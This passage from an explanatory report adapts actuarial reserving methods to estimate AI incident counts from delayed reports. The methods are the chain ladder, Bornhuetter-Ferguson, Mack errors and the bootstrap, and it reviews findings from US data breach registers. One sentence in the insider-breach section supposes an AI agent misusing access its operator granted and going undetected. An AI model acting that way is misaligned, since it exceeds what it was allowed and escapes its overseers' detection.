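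Which version suits AI incidents is an open question, and answering it will take a lot of data. The choice affects the margin of error much more than the estimate, since the negative binomial version's estimates stay close to the chain ladder's. Van Oirbeek also warns that a very small κ (below 3) should be investigated, because it can be a sign that the model has treated a calendar effect or bad data as noise.

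### Delays too long to have been seen

On 31 December, the register contains no Q4 incident that takes more than three months to report, because those reports will arrive later. It includes only incidents with delays short enough that the report has already arrived. This selection, which statisticians call **right truncation**, makes reporting look faster than it is.

Measuring the delay from all reports on file, though natural, makes the estimate for recent quarters too low. Of the 355 reports in the example, 186 (52%) arrived in the quarter of the incident. Dividing Q4's 54 reports by that share gives 103 incidents instead of 135. The share is too high because it combines older quarters with recent ones whose slow reports haven't arrived yet. The same problem creates a false trend in the average delay. Q4 incidents already on file must have been reported within three months, so a plot of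 average delay by quarter will make companies appear to be reporting faster. The chain ladder avoids both errors because each factor uses only quarters with data in both of the columns it compares.

This method cannot by itself account for delays longer than the table covers. The calculation treats Q1 as complete at 100 only because the register is a year old and could not yet contain later reports. Actuaries multiply the estimate by a further number, the tail factor, to allow for reports that arrive after the last column.

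One way to estimate the tail factor, described by Mack, is to extend the pattern of the earlier factors. Subtracting 1 from each factor leaves 1, 0.2 and 0.0417. The logarithms of these numbers fall on nearly a straight line, and continuing the line gives further growth of about 0.8%, then 0.2%, then practically nothing. Together these give a tail factor of 1.011, which adds five incidents to the 465. But Mack says the factor has to be plausible, and that the final figure comes from the actuary's personal assessment.

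For AI incidents, that assessment would rest on little evidence. If they were reported as quickly as larger data breaches, of which Avanzi and colleagues found about 80% reported within a year, the tail factor would be 1.25 and the total 581. Extending a smooth line also can't account for incidents that emerge when a lawsuit opens a company's old logs. It is probably best for a young register to publish its estimate as "incidents reported within a year", which the table can support, and to give the tail separately.

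### When a quarter has two reports, or none

A frontier AI register may never receive 54 reports in a quarter, because few companies have to report and the legal definitions are narrow. Suppose the ultimate count averages five reports a quarter, and 40% of them arrive by the end of the quarter. The register would then have two reports on average at that point, and under a Poisson model it would have none about one time in seven.

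The chain ladder multiplies the first count by a factor, so a first count of zero always gives an ultimate count of zero. One report gives an estimate of 2.5 and two give 5, so a single report changes the estimate by half the true quarterly number. Avanzi and colleagues put less emphasis on parts of their breach data that averaged fewer than five notifications per cell, because they found it hard to learn from them. Most AI registers would start with counts below that level.

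Zeros elsewhere in the table can make the calculation fail. Van Oirbeek notes that a scattered zero does no harm, but if a whole row or column is zero, the fitting procedure has no finite answer for it. Even without zeros, a small triangle has few cells relative to the number of values the model must estimate. The four-quarter example has ten cells, from which the model must estimate four quarterly levels and three free shares. That leaves only three cells' worth of information for checking whether the model fits.

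*Stochastic loss reserving with mixture density neural networks* (2021) uses a rule of thumb to correct for a low first cell. When the newest quarter's level is below the average of all quarters (on a logarithmic scale), the rule replaces it with the average of the previous three quarters. If Q4 in the example had started with no reports, the rule would give it about 110 incidents. That is a far better guess than zero, and good enough for the rule's purpose, which was to make the comparison with a benchmark fair. A regulator should be more careful with the rule because it raises low quarters but leaves high ones unchanged, so it would hide a real fall in incidents after a safety measure from the newest estimate.

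Other remedies reduce the number of things to estimate. The analyst can use half-years instead of quarters, or pool the delay pattern across several registers with similar rules. A smooth curve can also replace the separate column shares. Avanzi and colleagues started from the Hoerl curve, in which the logarithm of the expected count depends on the development period and its logarithm. The curve rises steeply and then tails off, and two numbers describe its shape however long the delay pattern is. Van Oirbeek suggests pulling the quarterly levels toward a common average, because the basic model estimates each quarter's level from that quarter alone.

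The best-known remedy is the one that Bornhuetter and Ferguson proposed in their 1972 paper. It keeps the reports already received and adds the number that the analyst would have expected to be outstanding before looking at the quarter's count:

**ultimate count = reports so far + expected ultimate count × share still unreported**

Suppose the analyst expected 120 incidents in Q4, and the first count is 54. If 60% are still unreported, the estimate is 54 + 120 × 0.6 = 126. Had the first count been zero, the estimate would be 72. With this method, an extra report raises the estimate by one instead of 2.5.

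The estimate of 126 is also a weighted average of the chain ladder's 135 and the expected 120, with 40% of the weight on the chain ladder because 40% of the reports have arrived. As the quarter ages, the weight shifts to the actual reports. With the same expectation of 120, the estimates are 123 for Q3 and 106.8 for Q2, both within one report of the chain ladder's figures. The choice of expectation therefore matters mainly for the latest quarter, which is also the quarter people will ask about.

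That expectation could be the average of the earlier quarters, which is 110. A rate per unit of exposure might be better. If past quarters had one reportable incident per ten million sessions and Q4 had 1.2 billion sessions, the expectation is 120. An analyst could also use figures from another register or ask experts. Whatever the source, the analyst has to set the expectation without using the 54 reports, or they will be counted twice.

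Each source can give a wrong expected count. Past averages lag behind a surge. Suppose incidents doubled and Q4's true ultimate count is 240, of which 96 have been reported. The chain ladder gives 240. Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method, still using an expected count of 120, gives 168 and so misses more than half of the rise. That is a serious objection in a field that changes as fast as AI. Session counts usually come from the developer, which has an interest in the result, and another register may define incidents differently. The method also takes the 60% of reports still to arrive from the same triangle as before, so it doesn't correct a wrong delay pattern.

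For a small register, the method that uses a prior expectation is still clearly better, because the alternative can give an estimate of zero after one quarter with no reports. It would help to publish the estimate under two or three different expectations. If the results differ widely, they depend mostly on the expectation chosen.

### How far off the estimate could be

Even if the model is right, the estimate of 135 for Q4 can be wrong for three reasons. The number of reports still to come is random, the 54 already received could by chance have been 48 or 60, and the development factors are estimated from a handful of past quarters. Under the plain Poisson model, these contribute standard errors of about 9, 11 and 10 respectively. Adding their squares and taking the square root gives a combined standard error of about 17, and so a rough 95% range of 100 to 170.

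For Q3 the standard error is only about 7. The estimate rose from 124 in Q3 to 135 in Q4, but with errors of this size the rise could easily be chance. If the counts have twice the Poisson variance, the standard error for Q4 grows to 24.

Mack derived a standard error that doesn't assume a particular distribution for the counts. His formula estimates the noise from how much the individual quarters' ratios in the triangle scatter around each development factor. For each remaining development step, it adds one term for the randomness of the quarter's own growth and another for the uncertainty in the factor. The first term shrinks as the quarter's count grows, and the second shrinks as the factor is based on more reports.

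Mack's formula gives Q4 of the invented triangle a standard error of 1.6. This is unrealistically small because the example's ratios barely vary. They are 2.00, 1.98 and 2.02 for the first step and all the same for the next. Real ratios are never this regular. In one of Mack's own examples, on mortgage guarantee insurance, the standard error was 133% of the amount still to come for the newest year and 26% for all years together. A register with few rows could produce regular ratios by chance, so an analyst who gets a very small error from Mack's formula should compare it with the Poisson figure before publishing it.

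The formula also may not suit small registers. Engler and Lindskog (2024), in *Mack's estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound poisson setting*, derive it from a standard model of randomly arriving claims, but the derivation relies on the exposure being large, and five incidents a quarter is far from large.

The other common approach is the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with simulation. In Van Oirbeek's version it goes as follows:

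1. Fit the model to the real triangle.
2. Use the fitted model to generate an artificial triangle of the same shape.
3. Fit the model again to the artificial triangle, which gives slightly different factors.
4. Simulate the future reports from the new fit and add them up.
5. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the totals.

Careless versions of the simulation skip the third step and treat the estimated factors as if they were the true ones. Van Oirbeek finds that in triangles of typical size, the uncertainty in the factors is about as large as the randomness of the future reports, so ignoring it makes the ranges too narrow.

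An older variant reshuffles the differences between actual and fitted counts instead of drawing from a distribution. Van Oirbeek considers the 55 differences in a ten-row triangle too few for estimating rare, extreme outcomes, and the four-quarter triangle has only ten. *Generalized Log-Normal Chain-Ladder* objects on more basic grounds that nobody has fully described the model behind this bootstrap, so it is hard to show when it works.

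With small tables, the fit in Van Oirbeek's version tends to understate the scatter, so he shrinks κ by a correction that depends on the number of cells and parameters. The corrected value is about 65% of the original for ten rows, and the same formula gives 30% for four rows. A correction that large is a reason for caution, and for small tables he recommends a Bayesian model, which starts from explicit prior beliefs about the levels and delays.

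None of these ranges covers the possibility that the model is wrong. Mack ended his 1993 paper by noting that the standard errors leave out the chance that future development will differ from past experience. If only 30% of Q4's reports had arrived in the first quarter, the true ultimate count would be 180, outside the range of 100 to 170. The range also leaves out reports that never arrive. For AI incidents these are probably the larger risks, and anyone who publishes a range of 100 to 170 should state that it holds only if reporting delays have stayed the same.

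### Working from individual reports

A triangle discards the exact dates of incidents and reports. It treats an incident on 1 October and one on 20 December alike, though by New Year's Eve the first has had 91 days to be reported and the second only 11. Models of individual reports use the exact dates. They describe the rate at which incidents happen, which can change from day to day, and the distribution of the reporting delay.

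To account for right truncation, the analyst fits the model using the probability of each delay given that it was short enough to be observed. If an incident happened 91 days ago and was reported after 30, its contribution to the fit is the probability of a 30-day delay divided by the probability of a delay of at most 91 days. The analyst then uses the fitted delay distribution to weight each report to account for incidents not yet reported. Suppose that 60% of delays are at most 91 days and 15% are at most 11. On 31 December, each report of a 1 October incident then counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.7 incidents, and each report of a 20 December incident counts as 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

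This has three advantages for AI incidents. The analyst can update the estimate on any day, without waiting for the quarter to end. The delay can depend on the type of incident, so a public chatbot failure can have a different delay pattern from a theft of model weights. A delay curve with two parameters may also be easier to fit to 30 reports than a triangle with a separate share for each column.

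An individual model depends more heavily than a triangle on accurate dates and on the shape of the delay curve. An incident date that is two weeks off doesn't affect a quarterly triangle if it still falls in the right quarter, but it changes the delay that an individual model uses. Estimates for the last few days before the cut-off are especially unreliable, since one report from those days may represent seven incidents or twenty. Outsiders also can't fit an individual model to annual summaries, whereas the chain ladder needs only a small table of counts by quarter.

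The two approaches are closely related. Van Oirbeek derives the triangle's model by starting from individual claims that arrive at random and adding them up by cell. He also notes that insurers still mostly use triangles because they are simple, transparent and robust. For an AI register, it probably makes sense to start with the triangle and use individual reports to check it, especially when the mix of incident types is changing.

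### Correcting the counts of AI incidents

Outsiders cannot access the state registers, so the AI Incident Database is the obvious place to try these methods. The quickest correction is year-to-date scaling, which divides this year's count so far by the share of incidents in earlier years that had happened by the same date. If 60% of incidents in earlier years had happened by the end of August, and the database has 150 incidents for January to August this year, the estimate for the full year is 250.

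Scaling 150 up to 250 accounts for September to December but does almost nothing to correct for late reports. The 60% comes from earlier years whose records are now nearly complete, while the 150 is a recent count that is still missing incidents. If only 80% of the incidents from January to August are in the database by the end of August, the true number for those months is about 188 and the full year should come to about 313, so the estimate of 250 is a fifth too low. Adding an uncertainty range around 250 wouldn't fix this, because the range would be centered on the wrong number.

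To correct this, the analyst should divide by the share of a past year's eventual total that was *in the database* on 31 August of that year (48% in this example). This requires dated copies of the database, and it turns year-to-date scaling into a chain ladder with years as rows. It also assumes that incidents are spread over the year as before. If they are rising quickly, a larger share will occur after August, and the estimate will again be too low.

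The AI Index's 2023 count grew between editions by a development factor of 1.21, which gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) concludes from the Index that documented incidents have more than doubled since 2023. Applying the factor to the initial 2025 count of 362 gives nearly 440, which would mean they have almost tripled. This shows that the correction matters, but the factor comes from a single year, so the result is too weak to publish as an estimate.

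*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* makes a more serious attempt, measuring the delay for each incident. For deepfakes since 2021, half of the incidents had a report within a day, and 97.7% within four months. The researchers therefore scale up only the last four months' counts, by at most a factor of five. They acknowledge that this cap will leave recent counts too low if the real delays have a longer tail, and that a few low months at the end could look like a real decline, though those months make up less than a tenth of the 43 months they average over.

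For self-driving cars, the study fits a log-normal curve, which has many short delays and a few very long ones. This curve fitted better than two alternatives. If its parameters are in days, like the study's other delay figures, it gives a typical delay of about 17 days, with nearly a fifth of delays longer than six months. The correction nevertheless stops at six months, a cut-off taken from the delays observed so far. Those delays are right-truncated, and the researchers also dropped any longer than five years. Recent self-driving incidents are therefore probably still undercounted after the correction.

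The recorded incident dates can also make delays look too short. According to the AI Incident Database's *Editorial and Research Guide*, editors should enter the date of the event, or else the date when harm first occurred. If neither is available, they can use the date of a filing or first report, and as a last resort the date of publication. An incident dated by its first report has a recorded delay of zero, which may explain some of those very short deepfake delays.

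The database's chart of reporting lag measures the time from an incident to its first published news report, which leaves out the wait before an editor adds the incident to the database. If the study's "report date" is also the date of the news story, its correction doesn't account for this editorial delay. A triangle built from dated copies of the database would include the delay, because the copies show when each incident appeared there.

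The chain ladder is poorly suited to the OECD's monitor. The monitor groups news stories into incidents within a four-day window, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that coverage of a single incident can continue for months or years. A late story may therefore create a duplicate entry. A chain ladder would count these duplicates as late reports and add still more incidents to the latest months.

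## What the method found in US data breach registers

State registers of data breaches suit reserving methods better than AI incident databases do. In a study whose final version appeared in 2025, Avanzi and colleagues applied these methods to eight of the registers to find out whether data breaches had become more common. Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

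Those researchers mostly used three databases: the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's Data Breach Chronology and commercial collections from Advisen and SAS. All three draw on several kinds of source, and outsiders don't know their exact rules for including a breach.

The trend in the Chronology's public archive can rise or fall depending on the years chosen, partly because of how the data were collected. The California attorney general supplied almost 10% of the entries, but companies had no duty to report to that office before January 2012, so some of the growth after that date may come from the new duty. The archive also contains few breaches reported after 2018 and none after 2019, so the drop in its last years probably reflects missing data.

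Bernard Wong, who co-wrote the study, noticed that the Clearinghouse took much of its data from state attorneys general. Their files were public but "surprisingly untapped by researchers", he says in UNSW Business School's *Data breach reporting crisis*.

### Eight registers, fifteen triangles

As of June 2023, 17 attorneys general published the breach reports they received. Avanzi and colleagues used data from the eight whose files included both the breach date and the report date: California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington.

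They then split the reports by size, because Indiana, Maine and Montana require reports of all breaches, while California requires them only for breaches affecting more than 500 residents. Splitting by state and size produced 15 run-off triangles. Four had enough reports to support most of the conclusions: large breaches (more than 500 residents) in California, and small ones (fewer than 250) in Indiana, Maine and Montana.

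Each triangle starts at the date from which the register is complete. North Dakota began requiring reports in April 2015, but its published file starts with reports from January 2019, so the researchers dropped every North Dakota breach from before 2019.

They dated each breach from the earliest day it might have begun and removed breaches with no known date, which probably makes the delays look a little too short.

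### A delay curve that can change

The starting point is the over-dispersed Poisson model behind the chain ladder, which gives every occurrence quarter its own level and every development period its own share. For a register covering 30 quarters, that means estimating 59 numbers. Avanzi and colleagues replaced most of them with smooth curves, in what statisticians call a generalized additive model. For breaches from quarter i reported in development period j, it has this form:

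**log of expected reports = delay curve (j) + trend (i) + calendar effects (i + j − 1) + changes in the delay curve (i and j together) + unusual cells**

The delay curve describes how reports tail off. For small breaches, it is an exponential decline whose rate changes after the sixth period, with corrections for periods 1, 2 and 5. For large California breaches, it is a power curve whose steepness changes after the fourth period.

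The trend describes how many breaches occurred in each quarter, using a smooth line or curve with an optional jump at the start of 2020. Calendar effects raise or lower the number of all reports received in a particular quarter, and the last term accounts for single cells that the other terms don't explain.

The chain ladder lacks the model's terms for calendar effects, unusual cells and changes in the delay curve. The last of these matters most for the newest quarters. In Indiana, it takes effect in the last quarter of 2017. Each new quarter of breaches then adds 0.0406 × j to the log of the expected count, where j is the delay period. After ten quarters, this multiplies the expected count by about 1.5 for each further period of delay, up to the sixth, relative to the old curve. Reports therefore shift toward later periods, and further with each new quarter of breaches.

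The Indiana model needs 33 coefficients, far fewer than 59 but still a lot. According to the coefficient table in the appendix, 11 of the 30 occurrence quarters get a special adjustment because the smooth trend didn't fit them, which makes the close fit less impressive. For large California breaches, Avanzi and colleagues give a fitted total of 715 reports in the second development period, compared with 714 actual reports, but the model was fitted to those 714 reports. This check can reveal a badly shaped curve but not how well the model predicts.

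### Reports moved out of the first quarter

Most breaches of every size reached the register within a year, including 90% of small breaches and at least 80% of large ones. Within 18 months, 90% of large breaches had reached it.

Within that first year, reports came later and later. For large California breaches, the average delay grew from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 at the end of 2021, an increase of nearly eight weeks. These averages count the quarter of the breach as 1, so 3.4 means about seven months.

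| Register | Period compared | Average delay (quarters) | Reported in the quarter of the breach | Reported within four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, large | Early 2017 to late 2021 | 3.1 → 3.4 | 28% → 12% | 83% → 83% |
| Indiana, small | Mid-2017 to mid-2021 | 2.2 → 2.9 | 47% → 15% | 93% → 87% |
| Maine, small | Mid-2017 to mid-2020 | 2.4 → 2.7 | 48% → 13% | 90% → 94% |
| Montana, small | Mid-2017 to late 2021 | 2.6 → 2.6 | 35% → 12% | 86% → 94% |

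On average across the registers, the share of breaches reported in the quarter they happened fell from more than 30% in 2017 to less than 15% in 2021. These shares can be calculated for Indiana and Maine from the coefficients in the appendix.

In Montana, the average reporting delay hardly changed and the share of breaches reported within a year rose. An analyst who checked only those two figures would have concluded that reporting had not slowed. But the share reported in the same quarter as the breach fell from 35% to 12%. The method estimates the total for the newest quarter by dividing the reports received so far by this share, so using 35% instead of 12% would give about a third of the correct number.

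### From a falling count to a rising one

The table below shows how lengthening delays affect the trend in small Indiana breaches. The second column gives the counts from the triangle that Avanzi and colleagues published. The last two columns divide each count by the share of reports that should have arrived by then, first using the delays of 2014 to 2017 and then using the lengthening delays in the study's model. This is rougher than the study's method, which forecasts each empty cell in the triangle, and the estimates are rounded to the nearest five.

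| Quarter of the breach | Reports by end of June 2021 | Estimate with the old delays | Estimate with lengthening delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 341 | 355 | 345 |
| April–June 2020 | 300 | 315 | 315 |
| July–September 2020 | 233 | 250 | 260 |
| October–December 2020 | 244 | 275 | 325 |
| January–March 2021 | 183 | 225 | 390 |
| April–June 2021 | 61 | 130 | 395 |

The raw counts fall by more than 80%. After correcting for late reports with the old delays, breaches still seem to drop by almost two-thirds. The corrected counts rise when the correction uses the lengthening delays. A chain ladder on the whole triangle would probably give estimates between those in the last two columns, because it pools old and recent quarters. This is why Avanzi and colleagues advise insurers not to use the basic chain ladder for data breaches.

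The estimate in the last row is uncertain. By the end of June 2021, the register held only one development period for breaches from that quarter, too little to measure how quickly companies were reporting them. The model assumes that the delays kept lengthening at the same pace. If they had stopped lengthening a year earlier, about 21% of reports would have arrived in the first quarter, and the estimate from the same 61 reports would be roughly 295 breaches instead of 395.

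The evidence for a higher level of breaches since 2020 is much stronger than the evidence for the trend at the end of the series. Even before any correction, the Indiana register listed more breaches for each quarter of 2020 than for any quarter of 2019.

In most of the 15 triangles, the model finds a jump in the first quarter of 2020. The corrected counts then keep climbing for large California breaches and small Indiana ones, but level off at the higher rate in several other registers, including Montana's. Maine's usable data end with breaches from June 2020, so they cover little of the period after the jump.

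The paper presents the timing as support for the idea that the pandemic changed cyber risk, and UNSW Business School links the rise to remote work. That's plausible, but the registers don't record who was working from home, and anything else that changed at about the same time could also explain the jump.

Their description of the years before 2020 as "relatively stable" seems too strong for some registers. Indiana's has fewer than 300 small breaches for 2014, just over 600 for 2016 and about 700 for 2019, so the count more than doubled in two years before it levelled off. The register alone can't show whether breaches became more common or more companies learned that they had to report them.

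### Bursts from a single supplier

For some quarters, breach reports did not arrive along a smooth curve. Of the 152 small Indiana breaches that began in the third quarter of 2016, 43 reached the register a year later, between July and September 2017, while only nine had arrived in the third development period. Avanzi and colleagues found similar late spikes for the same quarter in the other large registers.

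They don't name a cause, but the dates fit the Sabre breach, which began in August 2016. Sabre told its hotel customers in June 2017, which means many of the hotels' reports would have arrived over the summer.

Washington had a more extreme case. At the end of June 2020, its register held two reports of large breaches that had begun in the first quarter of that year. It now lists 118 such breaches, 87 of them reported between July and September. No method in this family could have estimated 118 from two reports, because nothing in the earlier data resembled the surge that followed.

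The researchers gave early 2020 zero weight in four registers, including California's and Washington's, so that it would not distort the delay curve. This is sensible for estimating a typical delay, but that delay is then a poor guide to the quarters in which an estimate would have been most wrong. The researchers warn insurers not to be reassured by a low count in the first three quarters, since as much as 25% of the total can arrive in the fourth or fifth quarter.

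Reports also deviated from the model around the turn of the year. Indiana received 24% fewer reports than the model predicted in the last quarter of 2017 and 31% more in the next quarter. In Maine, reports were 29% below the prediction at the end of 2018 and 41% above it at the start of 2019. The study doesn't explain these swings. Since a surplus followed each shortfall, the most likely reason is that companies filed late or the state offices were slow to record reports.

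A swing like this can badly distort an estimate when it coincides with a real change in delays. Indiana had 15 small breaches from the last quarter of 2017 on file at the end of December. An analyst who expected the usual 47% to have arrived would have estimated a total of 32, but the register eventually held 104.

In the four largest registers, those of California, Indiana, Maine and Montana, growth rates often rose and fell in the same quarters, and reporting patterns all changed around 2017. These similarities don't count as four separate confirmations, because a company whose breach affects residents of several states reports it to each of those states that requires it, and one supplier's failure can add reports to all the registers at once. Avanzi and colleagues mention both explanations, along with the possibility that attackers were more active at some times than others, but they didn't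 match reports across states to find out which matters most.

### What the registers can't settle

The most important unanswered question is why the delays grew longer. Attackers may have become harder to detect, or companies may be taking longer to report what they have found. A regulator would respond very differently to these two causes, since a tighter reporting deadline only helps if companies are slow to report.

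Avanzi and colleagues couldn't separate the time taken to discover a breach from the time taken to report it, because most of the registers don't give the date of discovery. Maine's does, but only for three years of breaches. UNSW Business School lists notification rules, complex investigations and detection problems as causes of the longer delays. These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers didn't test any of them. They suggest extracting discovery dates from the letters that companies send to the people affected, which several states publish.

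Data from Maine weakly suggest that most of the reporting delay came before breaches were discovered. In September 2019 the state began to require reports within 30 days of discovery. The average delay for small breaches didn't shorten afterwards, and by mid-2020 it was slightly longer than at the end of 2018. However, the data cover only three full quarters under the new deadline, and the pandemic began in the middle of them.

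The data end in 2021, so the study can't show whether delays have continued to lengthen. Almost all of the reports that were missing in 2021 should have arrived by now, so anyone can download the registers and test the forecasts against them.

The conclusion about frequency also depends on companies' propensity to report breaches staying constant. The researchers chose their data to make this plausible. Each register has one legal definition, and they use only the years after reporting became mandatory. In the preprint, Avanzi and colleagues assume a constant propensity because they have "no reason to believe" it varied. This assumption is better founded than it would be for a database compiled from the news, but they concede that stronger penalties, for example, could make companies report more. If companies became more willing to report in 2020, the corrected counts would show the same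 rise even if breaches had not become more frequent.

### Other estimates, and who reports late

Two other groups have estimated late reports of cyber incidents. One of them, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), used the Advisen database and also found an increase after 2020, but unlike Avanzi and colleagues, they found that incidents were already becoming more frequent before then. The two papers use different data, so each could be right about its own. Advisen takes some of its incidents from the media, so growing press interest could explain part of the earlier rise.

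Avanzi and colleagues also object that the Eling model is opaque. It includes terms that let the delay change, but the Eling paper doesn't give their formula, so a reader can't tell how much the result depends on them. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022) modeled reporting delays industry by industry. Avanzi and colleagues count both papers among those that give too little weight to changes in delays over time. This criticism is serious because, as the Indiana example showed, the choice of delay pattern decides whether the newest counts rise or fall.

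The size of a breach is one predictor of a late report, and who caused it may be another. *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches* (Jia, Pan and Shan, 2026) analyzed 19,255 incidents from a newer version of the Clearinghouse's Chronology, covering 2005 to 2024. Breaches by insiders, such as a dishonest employee, came to light about 79 days later than other breaches, even though they exposed fewer records. Insiders have legitimate access, so they don't set off the alarms that companies install against intruders. An AI agent that misuses access its operator gave it could be hard to detect for the same reason.

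Reporting delays may also vary by industry. Jia and colleagues cite research in which schools and universities took the longest to report ransomware breaches, at 4.8 months on average. They suggest that finance and healthcare tend to respond faster because they face stricter laws.

The delays in Jia and colleagues' data look surprisingly short, with an average of 59 days and a median of 30, while large California breaches took several months on average to be reported. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting date. Jia and colleagues measure from either the date the breach occurred or the date the company discovered it, while the registers' delays run from the earliest possible date of occurrence. Mixing the two dates makes reporting look faster and hides how long breaches took to detect. It also complicates the insider result, since a type of breach could appear slow partly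 because its records more often give the date it occurred.

Their analysis doesn't test whether delays lengthened, because it leaves out the year of the breach. But it suggests that the average delay could also have grown because insider breaches, or large ones, became a bigger share of the total, even if no type of breach took longer to report. Avanzi and colleagues account for size by analyzing large and small breaches separately, but their triangles don't separate insider breaches from hacks.

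## Detecting and correcting a change in reporting delay

If companies start to report more slowly and the analyst doesn't notice, the estimate for the newest quarter can be half of what it should be. For example, suppose a quarter will eventually have 135 reports. Normally 40% of them arrive by the end of the quarter, so the register holds 54, and the chain ladder multiplies these by 2.5 to get 135. The table shows the estimates if the 40% share changes but the number of incidents doesn't.

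| Share of reports that arrive in the first quarter | Reports on file | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter-Ferguson, expecting 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27 | 67.5 | 99 |
| 40% | 54 | 135 | 126 |
| 60% | 81 | 202.5 | 153 |

When only 20% arrive, the register has 27 fewer reports than normal. The chain ladder multiplies this shortfall by 2.5, so its estimate drops by 67.5. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method adds the same 72 reports (60% of the expected 120) to whatever has arrived, so its estimate drops by only 27. That leaves it 36 too low, because it was already 9 too low from expecting 120 reports when the true number is 135.

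The drawback is a slow response to real changes in incident frequency. If delays had stayed the same and incidents had halved, the register would hold the same 27 reports. The correct estimate would then be 67.5, and an estimate of 99 would be almost 50% too high.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's textbook *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* describes a compromise called the Benktander method, which runs the Bornhuetter-Ferguson calculation twice, using the first result as the expected count the second time. Here that gives 27 + 99 × 0.6 = 86.4, which is closer to the chain-ladder estimate. In the textbook's invented example of a car insurer whose claims rose, Bornhuetter-Ferguson fell $163,000 short of the true IBNR and Benktander fell $29,000 short. When the insurer valued the claims on file more cautiously, which inflated the development factors, Bornhuetter-Ferguson was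 $205,000 too high and Benktander $239,000 too high. Benktander is therefore more accurate when claims really rise, but less accurate when a change in the development pattern distorts the factors.

### Four checks for a changed delay

The hypothetical register below eventually receives 100 reports of incidents from each quarter. Companies report incidents from Q4 onward more slowly. It is now the end of Q6.

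| Incidents that happened in | Reports after 1 period | 2 | 3 | 4 | Growth from period 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 40 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Q2 | 40 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Q3 | 40 | 80 | 96 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Q4 | 20 | 70 | 94 | | 3.5 |
| Q5 | 20 | 70 | | | 3.5 |
| Q6 | 20 | | | | |

The first step is to plot the development factors by occurrence quarter. Here the factor jumps from 2.0 to 3.5. The chain ladder pools all five values and gets 2.4, which is too high for the old pattern and too low for the new one. It estimates 61 reports for Q6 instead of 100.

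Real factors are noisy, so the analyst has to judge whether their level has changed. Venter's *Testing the Assumptions of Age-to-Age Factors* plots one factor from a large insurance triangle with its five-year moving average, which ranges between about 1.1 and 1.8. Drift like this is a reason to rely on recent years, but if the factors scatter widely around a fixed level, there is reason to use all the data, because averaging more of it cancels more of the noise.

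The analyst next checks for calendar effects by examining the residuals (the actual counts minus the fitted ones) along each diagonal of the triangle, which contains all the reports that arrived in one calendar quarter. Under the old pattern, the register should have received 4 reports of Q1 incidents in Q4, along with 16 of Q2 incidents, 40 of Q3 and 40 of Q4. It received 4, 16, 40 and 20. Only the newest incidents fell short, so the problem started with them. If the office had been slow to record reports that December, all four counts would have dropped, perhaps to 2, 8, 20 and 20.

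The Casualty Actuarial Society gives an example of this from a car insurer's data, after changes in the law and in how the insurer handled claims. Almost all the development factors on the diagonal for the end of 2004 were the highest in their columns, and many on the latest diagonal were the lowest.

Mack devised a formal test for this. It labels each factor as high or low for its column and counts the labels on each diagonal. If a diagonal has five factors, all five will fall on the same side by chance one time in 16. With three factors, this happens one time in four, so the test is of little use for a register only a year old. De Virgilis has written a version in the statistical language R. Venter prefers a regression with an extra variable for each suspect diagonal, which also measures the size of the effect.

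The most direct check is to track the share of reports that arrive in the first period, using actual totals rather than the chain ladder's estimates. In the opening example, the chain ladder divides 27 reports by the usual share of 40% to get an estimate of 67.5. Dividing 27 by that estimate therefore always gives 40%, even if the delay has changed. Using the actual total for Q4 means waiting until the end of Q7. A quicker check divides the first period's reports by those of the first two periods combined, which requires only one extra quarter. In the invented register, this ratio falls from 50% (40 of 80) to 29% (20 of 70).

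This check will be hard to do with a small register. The analyst needs about 40 reports from before the change and 40 from after it for a drop from 40% to 20% to be twice its standard error. A frontier AI register with five reports a quarter would need two years of data on each side of the change.

The analyst should also save every estimate and compare it with later estimates for the same quarter. The chain ladder's estimate for Q4 was 50 at the end of that quarter, 88 three months later and 98 three months after that. Its estimate for Q5 has risen from 55 to 90. One upward revision can be due to chance, but if the estimates for nearly every quarter rise after the first, reporting has probably slowed.

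All of these checks are worth running separately for each type of incident, because a change in the mix of types can lengthen the overall delay even if the delay for each type stays the same. The Casualty Actuarial Society gives the example of an insurer whose commercial car business was growing faster than its private one. This lengthened the overall reporting pattern, and both the Bornhuetter-Ferguson and Benktander methods gave an IBNR estimate that was too low.

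### When two explanations fit the same reports

Some changes leave no trace that any check could find. This small triangle shows new reports per period, not running totals.

| Incidents that happened in | New reports in period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
| Q2 | 80 | 40 | |
| Q3 | 100 | | |

One explanation is that incidents are rising by 25% a quarter and reporting habits haven't changed, with reports of each quarter's incidents still halving from one period to the next.

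The other is that the number of incidents is constant, but more companies learn about the reporting duty every quarter and file reports, including about old incidents, that they would otherwise never have filed. This raises the number of reports by 25% each calendar quarter. Without that effect, every row would be 64, 25.6 and 10.24. Multiplying these numbers by 1 for reports received in Q1, 1.25 for Q2 and 1.5625 for Q3 gives exactly the counts in the table. For example, the second cell in Q2's row counts reports received in Q3, so it is 25.6 × 1.5625 = 40.

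This is an **identification problem**, meaning that the data can't determine the answer however many reports there are. It arises because the occurrence period and the development period together fix the calendar period. An incident from quarter 2 whose report arrives in development period 2 must have its report in calendar quarter 3. If i is the occurrence period and j the development period, the calendar period is i + j − 1. With a steady trend in each, the model is:

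**log of expected reports = constant + a × i + b × j + c × (i + j − 1)**

Collecting the terms gives (a + c) × i + (b + c) × j plus a constant. The data can determine a + c and b + c, but not a, b and c separately. Moving any amount of calendar growth into the other two trends leaves every fitted count unchanged. Venter shows the same thing for growth rates, where the other two rates absorb the calendar rate.

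The choice can also affect the forecast. If incidents are rising, or if the calendar effect is responsible and keeps growing at 25%, 95 more reports will arrive for these three quarters. If the calendar effect is responsible but levels off because every company now knows about the duty, only 72 will arrive.

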